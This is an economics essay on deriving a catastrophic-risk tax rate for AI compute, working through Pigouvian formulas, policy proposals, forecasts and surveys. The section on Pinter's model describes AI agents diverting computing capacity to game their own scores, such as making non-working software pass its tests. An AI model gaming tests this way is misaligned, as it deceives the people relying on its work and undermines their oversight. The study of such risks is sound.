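# Estimating the catastrophic-risk cost of a unit of AI compute

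## What the tax rate is supposed to measure

AI compute is the calculation that computer chips do to build and run AI systems. Some economists and commentators have suggested taxing it, partly because the most capable systems might one day cause a catastrophe. This would be a corrective tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others and so gives them a reason to do less of it. At least in theory, the right rate for a corrective tax measures that harm, whereas the rate of an ordinary tax mostly reflects how much money the government wants to raise.

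### Externalities and Pigou's remedy

The theory goes back to the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who in 1920 described factories whose smoke fell on people with no say in the factories' business. He proposed a tax equal to the harm. Economists now call such harm an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who take no part in the decision that causes it, though Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Pigou never used the word. In The National's *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (2026), a columnist compares frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, to Pigou's smoking factories.

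Suppose a brickworks stands beside a row of houses, and its owner decides each week how many times to fire the kiln. The first firing makes a little smoke, which the wind clears. Each further firing adds to the smoke already there, so it does more damage than the one before. It also earns the owner less, because the customers willing to pay the most buy first.

| Firing in the week | Owner's profit | Harm to neighbours | Net gain to everyone |
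|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $10 | $90 |
| Second | $80 | $30 | $50 |
| Third | $60 | $50 | $10 |
| Fourth | $40 | $70 | –$30 |
| Fifth | $20 | $90 | –$70 |

Without a tax, the owner fires five times, because even the fifth firing makes $20. The street as a whole, including the owner, would be best off with three firings. A tax of $50 per firing would lead the owner to stop at three, because the third would still be profitable and the fourth would lose $10. That $50 is the marginal external cost, the harm to others from one additional unit, at the best level of activity.

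Dividing total harm by the number of units gives the wrong tax rate when some units do more harm than others. Suppose three firings do $90 of damage, an average of $30 each, and a fourth would earn the owner $40 before tax but do $70 of damage. With a $30 tax, the owner still makes $10 from the fourth firing, so it goes ahead. The average is too low here because each firing does more damage than the last. Where each extra unit does less harm than the last, the average is too high, and the tax stops some activity whose benefits exceed its harm.

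The two numbers may well differ for AI. A commenter on *Data taxation*, an Effective Altruism Forum proposal to slow AI progress by taxing training data, contrasted AI with carbon. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, so the same charge per litre suits them all. But the first company to train a new generation of model adds a good deal of risk by advancing the frontier, while a company that later trains a similar or weaker model adds less. If that is right, a flat rate charges the first company too little and later ones too much.

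At $50 a firing, the brickworks pays $150 a week in tax and causes $90 of damage. The government doesn't have to give any of this money to the neighbours, because the tax works by changing what the owner does. Externalities can also be good, as when one firm's discoveries help others, and the correct tax rate is the harm minus those benefits.

If the external harm is small, or the benefits outweigh it, there is little to correct and a compute tax only makes a useful input more expensive. Albrecht takes roughly this position in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, judging such a tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual benchmarks of public finance. He is arguing against a tax meant to slow automation, but a tax that matches a real external harm raises the total surplus he cares about, so for catastrophic risk the disagreement is about how large the harm is.

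### Catastrophic and existential risk

A corrective tax on AI compute would charge for an added probability of harm, because an AI catastrophe, unlike the weekly damage from smoke, may never happen. Catastrophic risk is the probability of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Faivre and Cen describe two routes to such harm: loss of control, in which AI systems turn on people, and severe misuse, such as someone using AI to develop a biological weapon. Existential risk is a narrower term that covers human extinction and, in many philosophers' usage, a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

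The loss from a catastrophe can be far smaller than the loss from extinction. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses Covid-19 as his example of a catastrophe in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), and puts its toll at more than 7 million people worldwide. Extinction today would kill about 8 billion, over a thousand times as many, before counting future generations. A forecast of "AI catastrophe" that doesn't distinguish between them leaves the loss uncertain by that factor.

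Faivre and Cen also count public fear and whatever society spends in response to it, a cost that arises even if the disaster never happens. An estimator could try to price this too, but it is separate from the expected harm of the catastrophe.

Developers bear some of the risk. Their staff and shareholders would die in an extinction, and a smaller disaster could bankrupt the firm. But ten thousand staff and shareholders would be only about one in 800,000 of the people now alive, and a firm cannot lose more than it has. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, starts its argument from the second limit. Limited liability caps a shareholder's loss at the amount invested. The law allows this because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can usually pay victims afterwards, but nobody could do so after an existential harm.

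Even a catastrophe far short of extinction could cost more than an AI company is worth. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, by Jones's count, and US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules, so an AI disaster of that size would cost about $13 trillion. The same Common Dreams piece cites press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, with a draft prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Selling the whole company at that price would cover less than a sixth of the loss. The owners would collect the gains from success, while other people would bear most of the loss from a disaster.

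### Operations, GPU-hours and chips

A tax also needs a unit. The basic unit of compute is the operation, or FLOP, which is one floating-point calculation such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to produce a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer its users. Most training and inference runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, and a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU. The worked examples here use the Nvidia H100. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal for a permit market in AI, prices this chip at $30,000.

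Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic on the circuits that multiply matrices, which is most of what an AI model does. *AI Cap-and-Trade* gives 1.3 × 10^14, the rating for the chip's general-purpose circuits. Combining a rate per operation from one source with a chip speed from another can therefore introduce a sevenfold error. The matrix circuits also run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a tax per operation would have to specify the precision.

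Real workloads run well below a chip's rated speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *AI Cap-and-Trade* assumes half the rated speed, which is more than many jobs reach. For a chip rated at 10^15 operations per second, that gives 1.8 × 10^18 operations per GPU-hour.

| Quantity | Operations | H100 GPU-hours at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot exchange of about 750 tokens (word fragments) | 8 × 10^14 | 0.0004, or 1.6 seconds |
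| One GPU-hour at half the rated speed | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1 |
| One H100 running for five years without a break | 8 × 10^22 | 44,000 |
| One training run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 56 million |
| A year of OpenAI's prompts, at 2.5 billion a day | 7 × 10^26 | 400 million |

The 8 × 10^14 figure comes from *AI Cap-and-Trade* and assumes a model with half a trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. The daily prompt count is from 2025, so the bottom row is probably an underestimate by now. Even at that count, a year of answering questions takes about seven times the compute of a 10^26 training run, the size at which California's frontier-model law starts to apply. A tax on every GPU-hour would therefore fall mostly on inference, which may or may not be where the danger lies.

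### Whether anyone has derived a rate

Jones ends his 2025 paper by asking, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?" He asks because he sees "huge externalities" in what AI laboratories do and thinks an unregulated market will almost certainly handle them badly. The paper works out how much a society should spend on reducing the risk and leaves the tax for further study. Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*

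Faivre and Cen, writing in July 2026, discuss the tax more directly but come less close to estimating a rate. They say a corrective rate should approximate the marginal external cost, and they include catastrophic risk among the harms a tax might address, but they call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". They also acknowledge an older objection that corrective taxes work badly when nobody can estimate the social cost. They reply that a government can deliberately set the rate low and still collect revenue. This is reasonable if the aim is to fund regulators or support displaced workers, two of their three reasons for taxing AI. The third is to discourage harm, and a deliberately low rate leaves an unknown part of that harm unpriced.

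Most of the political activity around AI taxes concerns harms other than catastrophe. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator survey published in October, sorts the options into data centre taxes, chip taxes, data taxes, taxes on AI companies and products, automation taxes and general reforms. Two of the 34 fall on chips: a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee. In his summary, the taxes are meant to raise revenue, collect a fair share from profitable companies, and address layoffs, speculative investment, concentrated power and the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours. The summary does not mention catastrophe. *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), a Brookings survey by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, came out the same month.

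The federal proposals in the United States explain their rates, where they have rates, in similar terms. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing from late November, covers three excise taxes on data centres:

- Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax gross revenue at a rate "to be determined", with a higher one for data centres that serve the largest cloud companies.
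- Senator Ruben Gallego's white paper proposes 10% of gross revenue.
- Senator Bernie Moreno's bill would charge each data centre the value of whatever incentives it received from state or local government.

Law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) attributes the momentum behind the Wyden draft to household costs, local opposition and the need for revenue. Representative Greg Casar's plan, covered in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts. None of these proposals bases its rate on an estimate of catastrophic risk. In August, Gordon and Patel complained in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that the debate had jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled what they were trying to do.

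Work that considers catastrophe, or a similar loss, is incomplete in other ways. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the tax on training should rise faster than the size of the run because he thinks the largest runs are the most dangerous. This argument doesn't determine the tax rates. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) gives a Pigouvian formula in which the best tax is the sum of three marginal external costs, one of which is the increase in expected loss per unit of AI use. The loss in that paper is a crisis caused by people relying too heavily on AI for their thinking. The formula could be applied to mass death, but with different quantities.

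*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modeling catastrophe and compute together. In its model, a laboratory divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent under one starting value and from 25 to 14 percent under another. Those starting values are assumptions, though, and the regulator in the model limits lost customer services and delay rather than setting a tax.

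### What an estimator needs

Applying Pigou's rule to compute requires estimating three things. One is a risk curve, which gives the probability of catastrophe at each level of compute. Expert surveys do not supply this curve. Jones cites a poll of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer put existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, but that is an estimate of total risk. The tax depends on the curve's slope, which is how much the probability changes when somebody adds compute, and two people who both answer 10% can disagree completely about that.

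Another is a loss figure, the money value of the catastrophe if it happens. The $13 trillion above is one such figure, for one event in one rich country. It would change with the number of deaths, the value placed on each life and the weight given to people not yet born.

Finally, the estimate needs a taxable unit, which could be operations, GPU-hours or chips. Chips are easier for a tax inspector to count than the "tokens" and "robots" in other proposals. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), even critics of vague drafting struggle to define those terms. Faivre and Cen advise that when a harm is hard to reverse, the tax should sit close to the upstream activity that produces it. For catastrophic risk, that points towards training. The unit also has to match the risk curve. If the curve gives risk per operation of training compute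 but the tax applies to GPU-hours of every kind, the estimator must work out which hours count before multiplying.

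## Writing the rate as a formula

In its simplest form the rate is a single multiplication:

rate = slope of the risk curve × loss figure

The slope is the probability of catastrophe that one more unit of compute adds. Suppose a unit raises the chance of a disaster by one in a billion, and the disaster would cost $13 trillion, the dollar value of a Covid-sized death toll in the United States. The expected harm is $13,000, so that is the tax on the unit. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and a real slope may well change as total compute grows.

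Multiplying the probability by the loss implies that society would pay no more than $13,000 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $13 trillion. People who buy insurance pay more than their expected loss, and a country facing ruin has a stronger reason to do so than a homeowner. An estimator can account for this by raising the loss figure without changing the formula.

### The part the developer already bears

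Some of the expected harm may fall on the developer, which then has a reason to hold back without any tax. Suppose that after a $13 trillion disaster the courts could take a $2 trillion company in full and hand it to the victims. The company would face $2,000 of the $13,000 in expected harm from each block, and the tax would need to cover only the other $11,000. Writing *s* for the developer's share of the loss, here 2/13 or about 15%:

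rate = (1 − *s*) × slope × loss figure

In practice, 15% is probably too much to deduct. The company's shares might be worth little after the disaster, other creditors would have claims on what remained, and the company might not be legally liable at all. If it isn't liable, *s* is zero and the charge stays at $13,000. For extinction, *s* is roughly the fraction of humanity that works for the developer or owns its shares. If that fraction is one in 800,000, the deduction from a $13,000 charge is less than two cents.

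The deduction also assumes that the developer and the regulator agree on the slope. A company that thinks its models are safe won't train less for fear of losing its $2 trillion.

### Benefits to other people

Compute can also help people who don't pay for it. If *b* is the external benefit of one more unit, the rate becomes:

rate = (1 − *s*) × slope × loss figure − *b*

An external benefit of $3,000 a block lowers the rate from $11,000 to $8,000. If the benefit is above $11,000, the rate is negative and the government should subsidise the compute. The software and medicines that customers buy mostly don't belong in *b*, because the price customers pay already gives the developer a reason to supply them.

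Albrecht thinks a subsidy is a real possibility, for two reasons. First, making chips and training models teaches the industry to do both more cheaply (learning by doing), so one firm's production lowers other firms' costs, but that firm doesn't collect what later buyers save. Second, compute resembles steam power or electricity, which economists call general-purpose technologies. They spread to most industries, keep improving and lead to inventions that their makers didn't foresee and don't profit from.

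He doesn't quantify either benefit, and he has doubts about both. The savings from learning might stay inside Nvidia, in which case they aren't external. He is also wary of externality arguments in general, since anyone can use them to assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone. He concludes that Pigou's principle doesn't obviously favour a tax.

That is fair, but it doesn't clearly favour a subsidy. Setting *b* to zero because nobody has measured it is as arbitrary as setting the slope to zero for the same reason, and the sign of the rate depends on which is larger. But at a loss of $13 trillion, an added risk of only about one in four billion cancels out a benefit of $3,000 a block.

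Some spillovers increase both the benefits and the risk. When competitors learn from one developer's training run how to train more cheaply, they make better products for everyone but also reach dangerous capabilities sooner. An estimate that includes the better products in *b* must also include the added risk in the slope.

The benefits and the risks may also come from different activities. Learning by doing in chip factories depends on how many chips people buy, while catastrophic risk might come mainly from a few very large training runs. A government could then subsidise chip production and tax the runs separately. The subtraction in the formula applies when a single rate has to account for both the benefits and the risks.

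### When a rival would train the same model

The slope can differ greatly between two companies doing the same thing. Suppose the first company to train a model at some new level of capability raises the chance of the $13 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, and nine companies that later train similar models each add one in a million. The first run causes $1.3 billion of expected harm and each later run causes $13 million. A flat charge that raised the same total would take about $142 million from every company, about a ninth of what the first one owes and eleven times what each of the others owes.

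The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who contrasted AI with motorists suggested taxing a new model only if it has more than, say, 30% as many parameters as the best current model, with the tax proportional to the excess. This assumes that danger depends on a model's size relative to the leader, an intuition the commenter admitted might not survive more thought. The commenter also doubted that a tax was the right tool. Taxes suit billions of scattered polluters, but perhaps fewer than five companies have a realistic chance of winning the race to human-level AI, so an international body could require them to get permission.

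Going first also matters less if somebody else was about to do it. Suppose companies A and B both plan the same run, and each would go ahead if the other dropped out. If A cancels, B trains the model and the risk is unchanged, and the same is true if B cancels. Charging each company only for the difference it makes individually gives a tax of zero for both, although together they create the whole $1.3 billion of expected harm.

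What to do about this depends on whether the tax reaches the rival. If A and B both face a charge of $1.3 billion for going first, and the model is worth less than that to either of them, neither trains it. B's willingness to step in is then no reason to give A a discount. But if B operates in a country without the tax, A's withdrawal achieves little, and A's rate should be lower. Writing *d* for the share of the effect that an untaxed rival would bring about anyway:

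rate = (1 − *d*) × [(1 − *s*) × slope × loss figure − *b*]

If *d* is one half, the $8,000 rate becomes $4,000. This discounts both the risk and the benefits, assuming the rival's model would bring both. If the benefits stay mostly in the country where the work happens while the risk is global, the rival reproduces only the risk. The rate is then half the $11,000 risk cost, or $5,500, minus the full $3,000 in benefits, which leaves $2,500. If *d* is three-quarters, the rate is −$250.

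A company can also replace a taxed training run with an untaxed one of its own abroad, which carries the same risk. Albrecht expects a compute tax that only the United States imposes to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity and taxes are cheapest. Regulators will find *d* hard to check because it describes what would have happened otherwise, and every developer gains by claiming that a competitor was weeks behind.

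### One run, a stock of chips, or the pace of growth

So far, "block of compute" could mean part of a training run or a chip in a data centre. Either might carry the risk, and the tax would look different in each case.

If the danger comes from creating a new system, the charge belongs on the training run and the developer pays it once. If it comes from the amount of compute available to run AI systems, every chip adds to the risk for as long as it works. A chip that adds one in five billion to the risk each year for five years adds about one in a billion over its life, so the charge is the same $13,000, paid at $2,600 a year.

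Third, the danger may come from speed, because faster growth in compute leaves safety work less time to catch up. Suppose the $13 trillion disaster would come from a system that somebody will build in any case, and each extra year of preparation would cut its probability by one percentage point. A run that brings the system forward by a day would do about $360 million of expected harm, however many operations it uses. Reaching the same total compute more slowly would do less harm. Compute that speeds up safety work would deserve a subsidy, as it would in Gan's model, where moving chips to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe.

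Climate economists have studied a similar hazard, one that grows with an activity and can't be undone. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, model a climate that may shift abruptly and permanently once it passes an unknown threshold. Their policymaker treats a year of warming without a shift as evidence that the threshold is higher. Applied to compute, this would mean that only runs larger than any before add risk, so a tenth run at a size that nine others had reached safely would be charged nothing for this hazard. The inference is weaker for AI, since a model that causes no harm in training can still cause harm a year later, when millions of people use it or someone steals it.

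In that model, the threat of a shift raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and it lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. Part of the added tax covers the higher chance of crossing the threshold. The rest, called the differential welfare impact, depends on how much more damage a ton of carbon does after the shift than before it.

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2014) put dollar figures on a similar split in *Climate Tipping Requires Precautionary Accumulation of Capital and an Additional Price*. In their model, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises with the stock of carbon in the air, and the catastrophe permanently cuts the economy's productivity by 20%. Ignoring the catastrophe gives a carbon price of $15 a ton. Including it gives $55 or $71, depending on whether each extra ton adds a constant or a growing amount to the hazard. The $71 divides as follows,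 with a dollar lost to rounding.

| Part of the carbon price | Dollars per ton | Counterpart in a compute tax |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage | 6 | Harms that happen without a catastrophe |
| Making the catastrophe more likely | 52 | Slope × loss figure |
| Making the catastrophe worse if it comes | 14 | Probability × increase in the loss |

The formula so far leaves out the bottom row. Expected harm is probability times loss, and one more unit of compute can increase both. Suppose the disaster already has a 1% chance of happening and a block of compute would add $100,000 to its cost, perhaps because AI would be running more of the economy when it failed. That adds $1,000 to the rate. For extinction, the addition is close to zero because the loss is already total.

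In the climate example, the hazard (the middle row) accounts for almost three-quarters of the price and the stakes for about a fifth. These figures assume that the 20% loss is permanent. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw found a weaker effect for a catastrophe that destroys buildings and machines, since an economy can rebuild them. They also found that society should save more beforehand to cushion the fall, which helps only if people survive the disaster.

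When a catastrophe can happen only once, a higher risk from other causes can lower the rate. If the world has a 90% chance of ending for some other reason, a block of compute can cause harm only in the remaining 10% of cases, and the $13,000 charge falls to $1,300. By this formula, someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone regardless of the next run should charge that run very little. Some climate models that allow a single tipping event show a similar effect, in which hotter forecasts can give a lower cost of carbon.

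### Three gaps in Pinter's model

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, presents a model in which AI capacity itself creates the risk. Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each agent values the firm's profit, but also a score it can earn without doing the job, for instance by making software pass its tests when the software doesn't work. The owner can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity, and the agent diverts some of it to raising the score. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output.

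Market prices partly restrain the agents. When they divert more, firms have less useful AI for their workers, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives agents more reason to work. The common loss has the opposite effect, because it would destroy profits without changing the agents' scores. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy can settle at diverting either 3% or 87% of its capacity, depending on what the agents expect each other to do. A third solution at 35% is unstable.

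Firm owners decide how much capacity to install, and Pinter finds three gaps between what an extra unit is worth to them and what it is worth to society:

- The direct risk gap is the harm in the basic formula. Extra capacity means more diversion, and more diversion makes the common loss likelier. The slope here has two links, from capacity to diversion and from diversion to probability.
- The incentive gap is a knock-on effect. As the loss becomes likelier, firms expect to keep less of their profit, so agents everywhere have less reason to do useful work, and output suffers.
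- The price gap would exist even if the risk never changed. When all firms add capacity together they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more of the new capacity.

Investors in this model stand to lose money in the disaster, and the market prices of their claims reflect that. They still over-invest, because each is too small to affect the probability of disaster and takes it as given. An estimator therefore can't conclude from investors' exposure to AI risk that the market has already corrected the over-investment. The developer's share *s* counts only losses that the developer can make more or less likely by its own choices. In an extension, Pinter lets one controller direct the agents of many firms. A large enough controller takes part of the risk into account, but it also takes into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bill, and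 either effect can be larger.

In the one-sector economy, all three gaps point towards too much capacity, as long as the feedback from risk to diversion isn't explosive. At the capacity the market chooses in the worked example, an extra unit costs 0.200 but society gains only 0.141 from it. Welfare is highest at 86% of that capacity. If firms hire workers before the agents decide how to use the capacity, the price gap disappears but the two gaps that involve risk remain.

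### A charge that helps in one sector and hurts in another

The case for a tax is less clear with two sectors. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices, and a finished product needs both. More AI capacity in the device sector means more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The return on useful work then rises in the software sector, so the agents there put less effort into raising their test scores.

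In the numerical example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents 0.25%. An extra unit of capacity in software raises total diversion by 0.634 units, while an extra unit in devices lowers it by 0.021. Pinter then calculates the effect of a small charge on capacity, with the government returning the money to households.

| Charge on | Effect on total diversion | Effect on welfare |
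|---|---|---|
| Software | –0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.024 | –0.007 |
| Both, at the same rate | –0.256 | +0.022 |

The effects are per unit of charge, starting from zero. Taxing software alone is the best of the three, and taxing devices alone does harm because it discourages the capacity that was keeping software agents honest. A tax on chips at the point of sale can't vary by the sector that will use them, so it resembles the equal charge in the bottom row. That charge still helps here and in all 27 variations that Pinter tries with different weights on the agents' scores. The gain is small, since a charge of a tenth of the average installation cost is worth about as much as a permanent 0.047% rise in consumption.

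About 94% of the benefit from expanding devices comes through the price gap. In 11 of the 27 variations, expanding the device sector raises welfare even though total diversion goes up, so an estimator who measured only the risk would get the sign of the device charge wrong. This result depends on the two goods being hard to substitute for each other. With the example's labour share of 0.4, it disappears once the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods, reaches 3.5.

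None of this gives a rate for extinction. In the model, the common loss destroys a fraction of income but kills nobody, and welfare is measured by the logarithm of consumption. As the fraction of income that survives approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit and the direct risk gap goes to infinity. The model also assumes the danger comes from agents working in firms, so it is much more relevant to a tax on installed capacity than to a tax on training runs. Pinter notes that real rates for each sector would need precise calibration against data.

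### Asking language models for the numbers

To get some idea of magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models to estimate the missing parameters, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families. Each gave three assessments of an imaginary British economy in which 10,000 identical software firms together used ten million hours of AI agents' work in a year. The models estimated how much capacity the agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would survive it. A common loss meant a shared event that destroyed at least 5% of annual output.

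| Quantity | Range over the twelve central assessments |
|---|---|
| Diversion with no common risk | 1% to 6.5% |
| Chance of a common loss at 10% diversion | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Share of income left after a loss | 80% to 90% |
| Resulting diversion, calculated | 1.0% to 6.6% |
| Resulting chance of a common loss, calculated | 0.10% to 1.33% |

The first three rows are the language models' answers, and Pinter calculated the other two from them. With every set of central answers, the economic model has a single outcome, in which diversion is low, and the feedback from risk raises diversion by at most 0.126 percentage points. Someone who accepts the model and the central answers can therefore mostly ignore the possibility of a slide into very high diversion.

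As Pinter says, the low diversion is largely an input. The agreement between the language models is also less reassuring than it looks, because they learned from much of the same text and may share mistakes. The set-up had small flaws too. Some models counted test-gaming inside one firm as diversion, while others counted only actions that reached shared systems, and Pinter couldn't verify which versions had answered.

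Multiplying each calculated probability by the income lost gives an expected loss between 0.012% and 0.24% of output, a twentyfold spread among central answers alone. The worst of the 36 scenarios the models also supplied combines an 83% chance of a common loss with a 70% loss of income, for an expected loss of 58% of output. Pinter found a combination of inputs within one model's stated ranges that allows three different outcomes for the same economy, but no model proposed it and the survey gives no way to tell how likely it is.

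The exercise doesn't produce a tax rate. Pinter didn't ask about the cost of installing capacity, so the calculation holds capacity fixed, whereas a tax works by changing it. The answers also give the risk at only one level of diversion, and the slope everywhere else comes from the formula Pinter assumed for the curve. He suggests next estimating the model from data on how much capacity agents actually divert and how they respond to prices and reward rules. Companies could collect such data, because agents game their tests often enough for the cases to be counted. Nobody has yet seen AI agents cause a loss of 5% of a country's output, so the probability of such a loss would still be a matter of judgement.

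## Estimating how catastrophic risk rises with training compute

The rate formula requires the slope of the risk curve, which no one can measure from past catastrophes because AI has not yet caused one. An estimator can instead start from forecasts of how much compute dangerous AI will need, measurements of how extra compute affects a model's abilities, or an expert's overall probability of disaster.

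Training runs differ in size by factors of many thousands, so it is easier to think about multiplying compute than about adding to it. The risk per tenfold is the added probability of catastrophe when training compute is ten times larger. Suppose it is one percentage point at every size. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 operations then adds a point, and so does going from 10^27 to 10^28, though the second step takes ten times as many operations. In that case:

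slope per operation = risk per tenfold ÷ (2.303 × compute)

The 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10, which is needed to convert a change in risk per tenfold increase in compute into a change per operation. As a check, a 1% increase in compute is 1/231 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. If each tenfold increase adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, adding 1% to a run of 10^26 operations adds about 43 in a million. The extra 1% takes about 560,000 GPU-hours, so each GPU-hour adds about one in 13 billion. At 10^27 operations, each GPU-hour adds about one in 130 billion.

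### The compute that transformative AI might need

Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If catastrophic risk comes from transformative AI, the risk from a training run of a given size is the probability that the run is large enough to produce such AI, multiplied by the probability that catastrophe follows if it does.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the first of these by comparing training runs with the computation done by brains and by evolution. It set out six comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a probability of being about right.

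| Anchor | What the training run resembles | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain learning as a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model practising tasks of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model practising tasks of hours or days | 30% |
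| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model practising tasks of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All the animal brains in evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | Something larger still | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors differ mainly in how long a model must act before it learns whether it did well. In a simplified version of Cotra's sum, a model running at 10^16 operations a second needs about 10^15 practice tasks, or three for each of its parameters. Training then takes 10^31 operations if each task lasts one second, and 10^38 if each lasts four months (about 10^7 seconds). Those totals match the ends of the range she gives for the median, and she called task length her biggest source of uncertainty.

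If 10^31 is the middle of the short-horizon anchor and 10^38 is the middle of the long-horizon one, the range between them contains half of the first (10 points of probability), half of the second (7.5 points), and nearly all of the genome and medium-horizon anchors (40 points). The total is about 57 points over seven tenfold increases in compute, which gives a rough slope of 8 points per tenfold increase.

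Cotra also reasoned that if 10^23 operations were enough for transformative AI, some company would have built it already. She therefore gave no weight to anything smaller and reduced the weight on everything up to 10^27. The same reasoning applies whenever a record run finishes without producing transformative AI. If 20 of the 100 percentage points of probability lay below the new record, the other 80 are scaled up to total 100, so a tenfold increase in compute that had 8 points now has 10.

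In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson extends Cotra's model to let AI speed up AI research. His median requirement is 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and he also works out what would change if it were 10^31. Both models forecast dates that now look late. Cotra's best guess was a 46% chance that developers could obtain the necessary compute by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and in August 2022 she moved her median date from 2050 to 2040.

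Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which is compute adjusted for how well algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than they had assumed. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model, the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, moved to 2030. Better algorithms shift the risk curve to the left. Six years of threefold annual algorithmic gains would cut Cotra's 10^31 to about 10^28.

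Forecasters have since largely dropped the biological anchors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, reportedly kept Cotra's framework but used his own estimate of the compute AGI needs. Alexander thinks the anchors hardly mattered, because the forecast date barely changes if you keep only the one that assumes a brain-sized model learning from tasks that take hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

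The anchors matter more for setting a tax than Alexander's defence suggests. The forecast date depends mostly on the middle of the distribution, but the tax depends on the slope, which is set by the distribution's width. An estimator who kept only the medium-horizon anchor and spread its probability evenly over four tenfold increases in compute would find that each increase adds 25 percentage points to the probability of arrival, instead of 8.

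A forecast of when AGI will arrive can also be used to estimate how much each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the probability of AGI. Suppose an estimator reads Crox's result as a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will increase tenfold a little over four times between late 2026 and the end of 2030. That gives about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase.

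### How likely catastrophe is once such AI exists

Most survey estimates are of the total risk from AI, which already accounts for the chance that transformative AI never arrives. The chance of catastrophe if it does arrive should be at least as high, unless much of the total risk comes from weaker systems.

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It appears to be the poll that Jones cites. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered it and the middle 90% of their answers ranged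 from 0% to 70%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The research group AI Impacts ran this survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It published the 2024 round only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes and 26% gave at least 25%. They answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts drew from.

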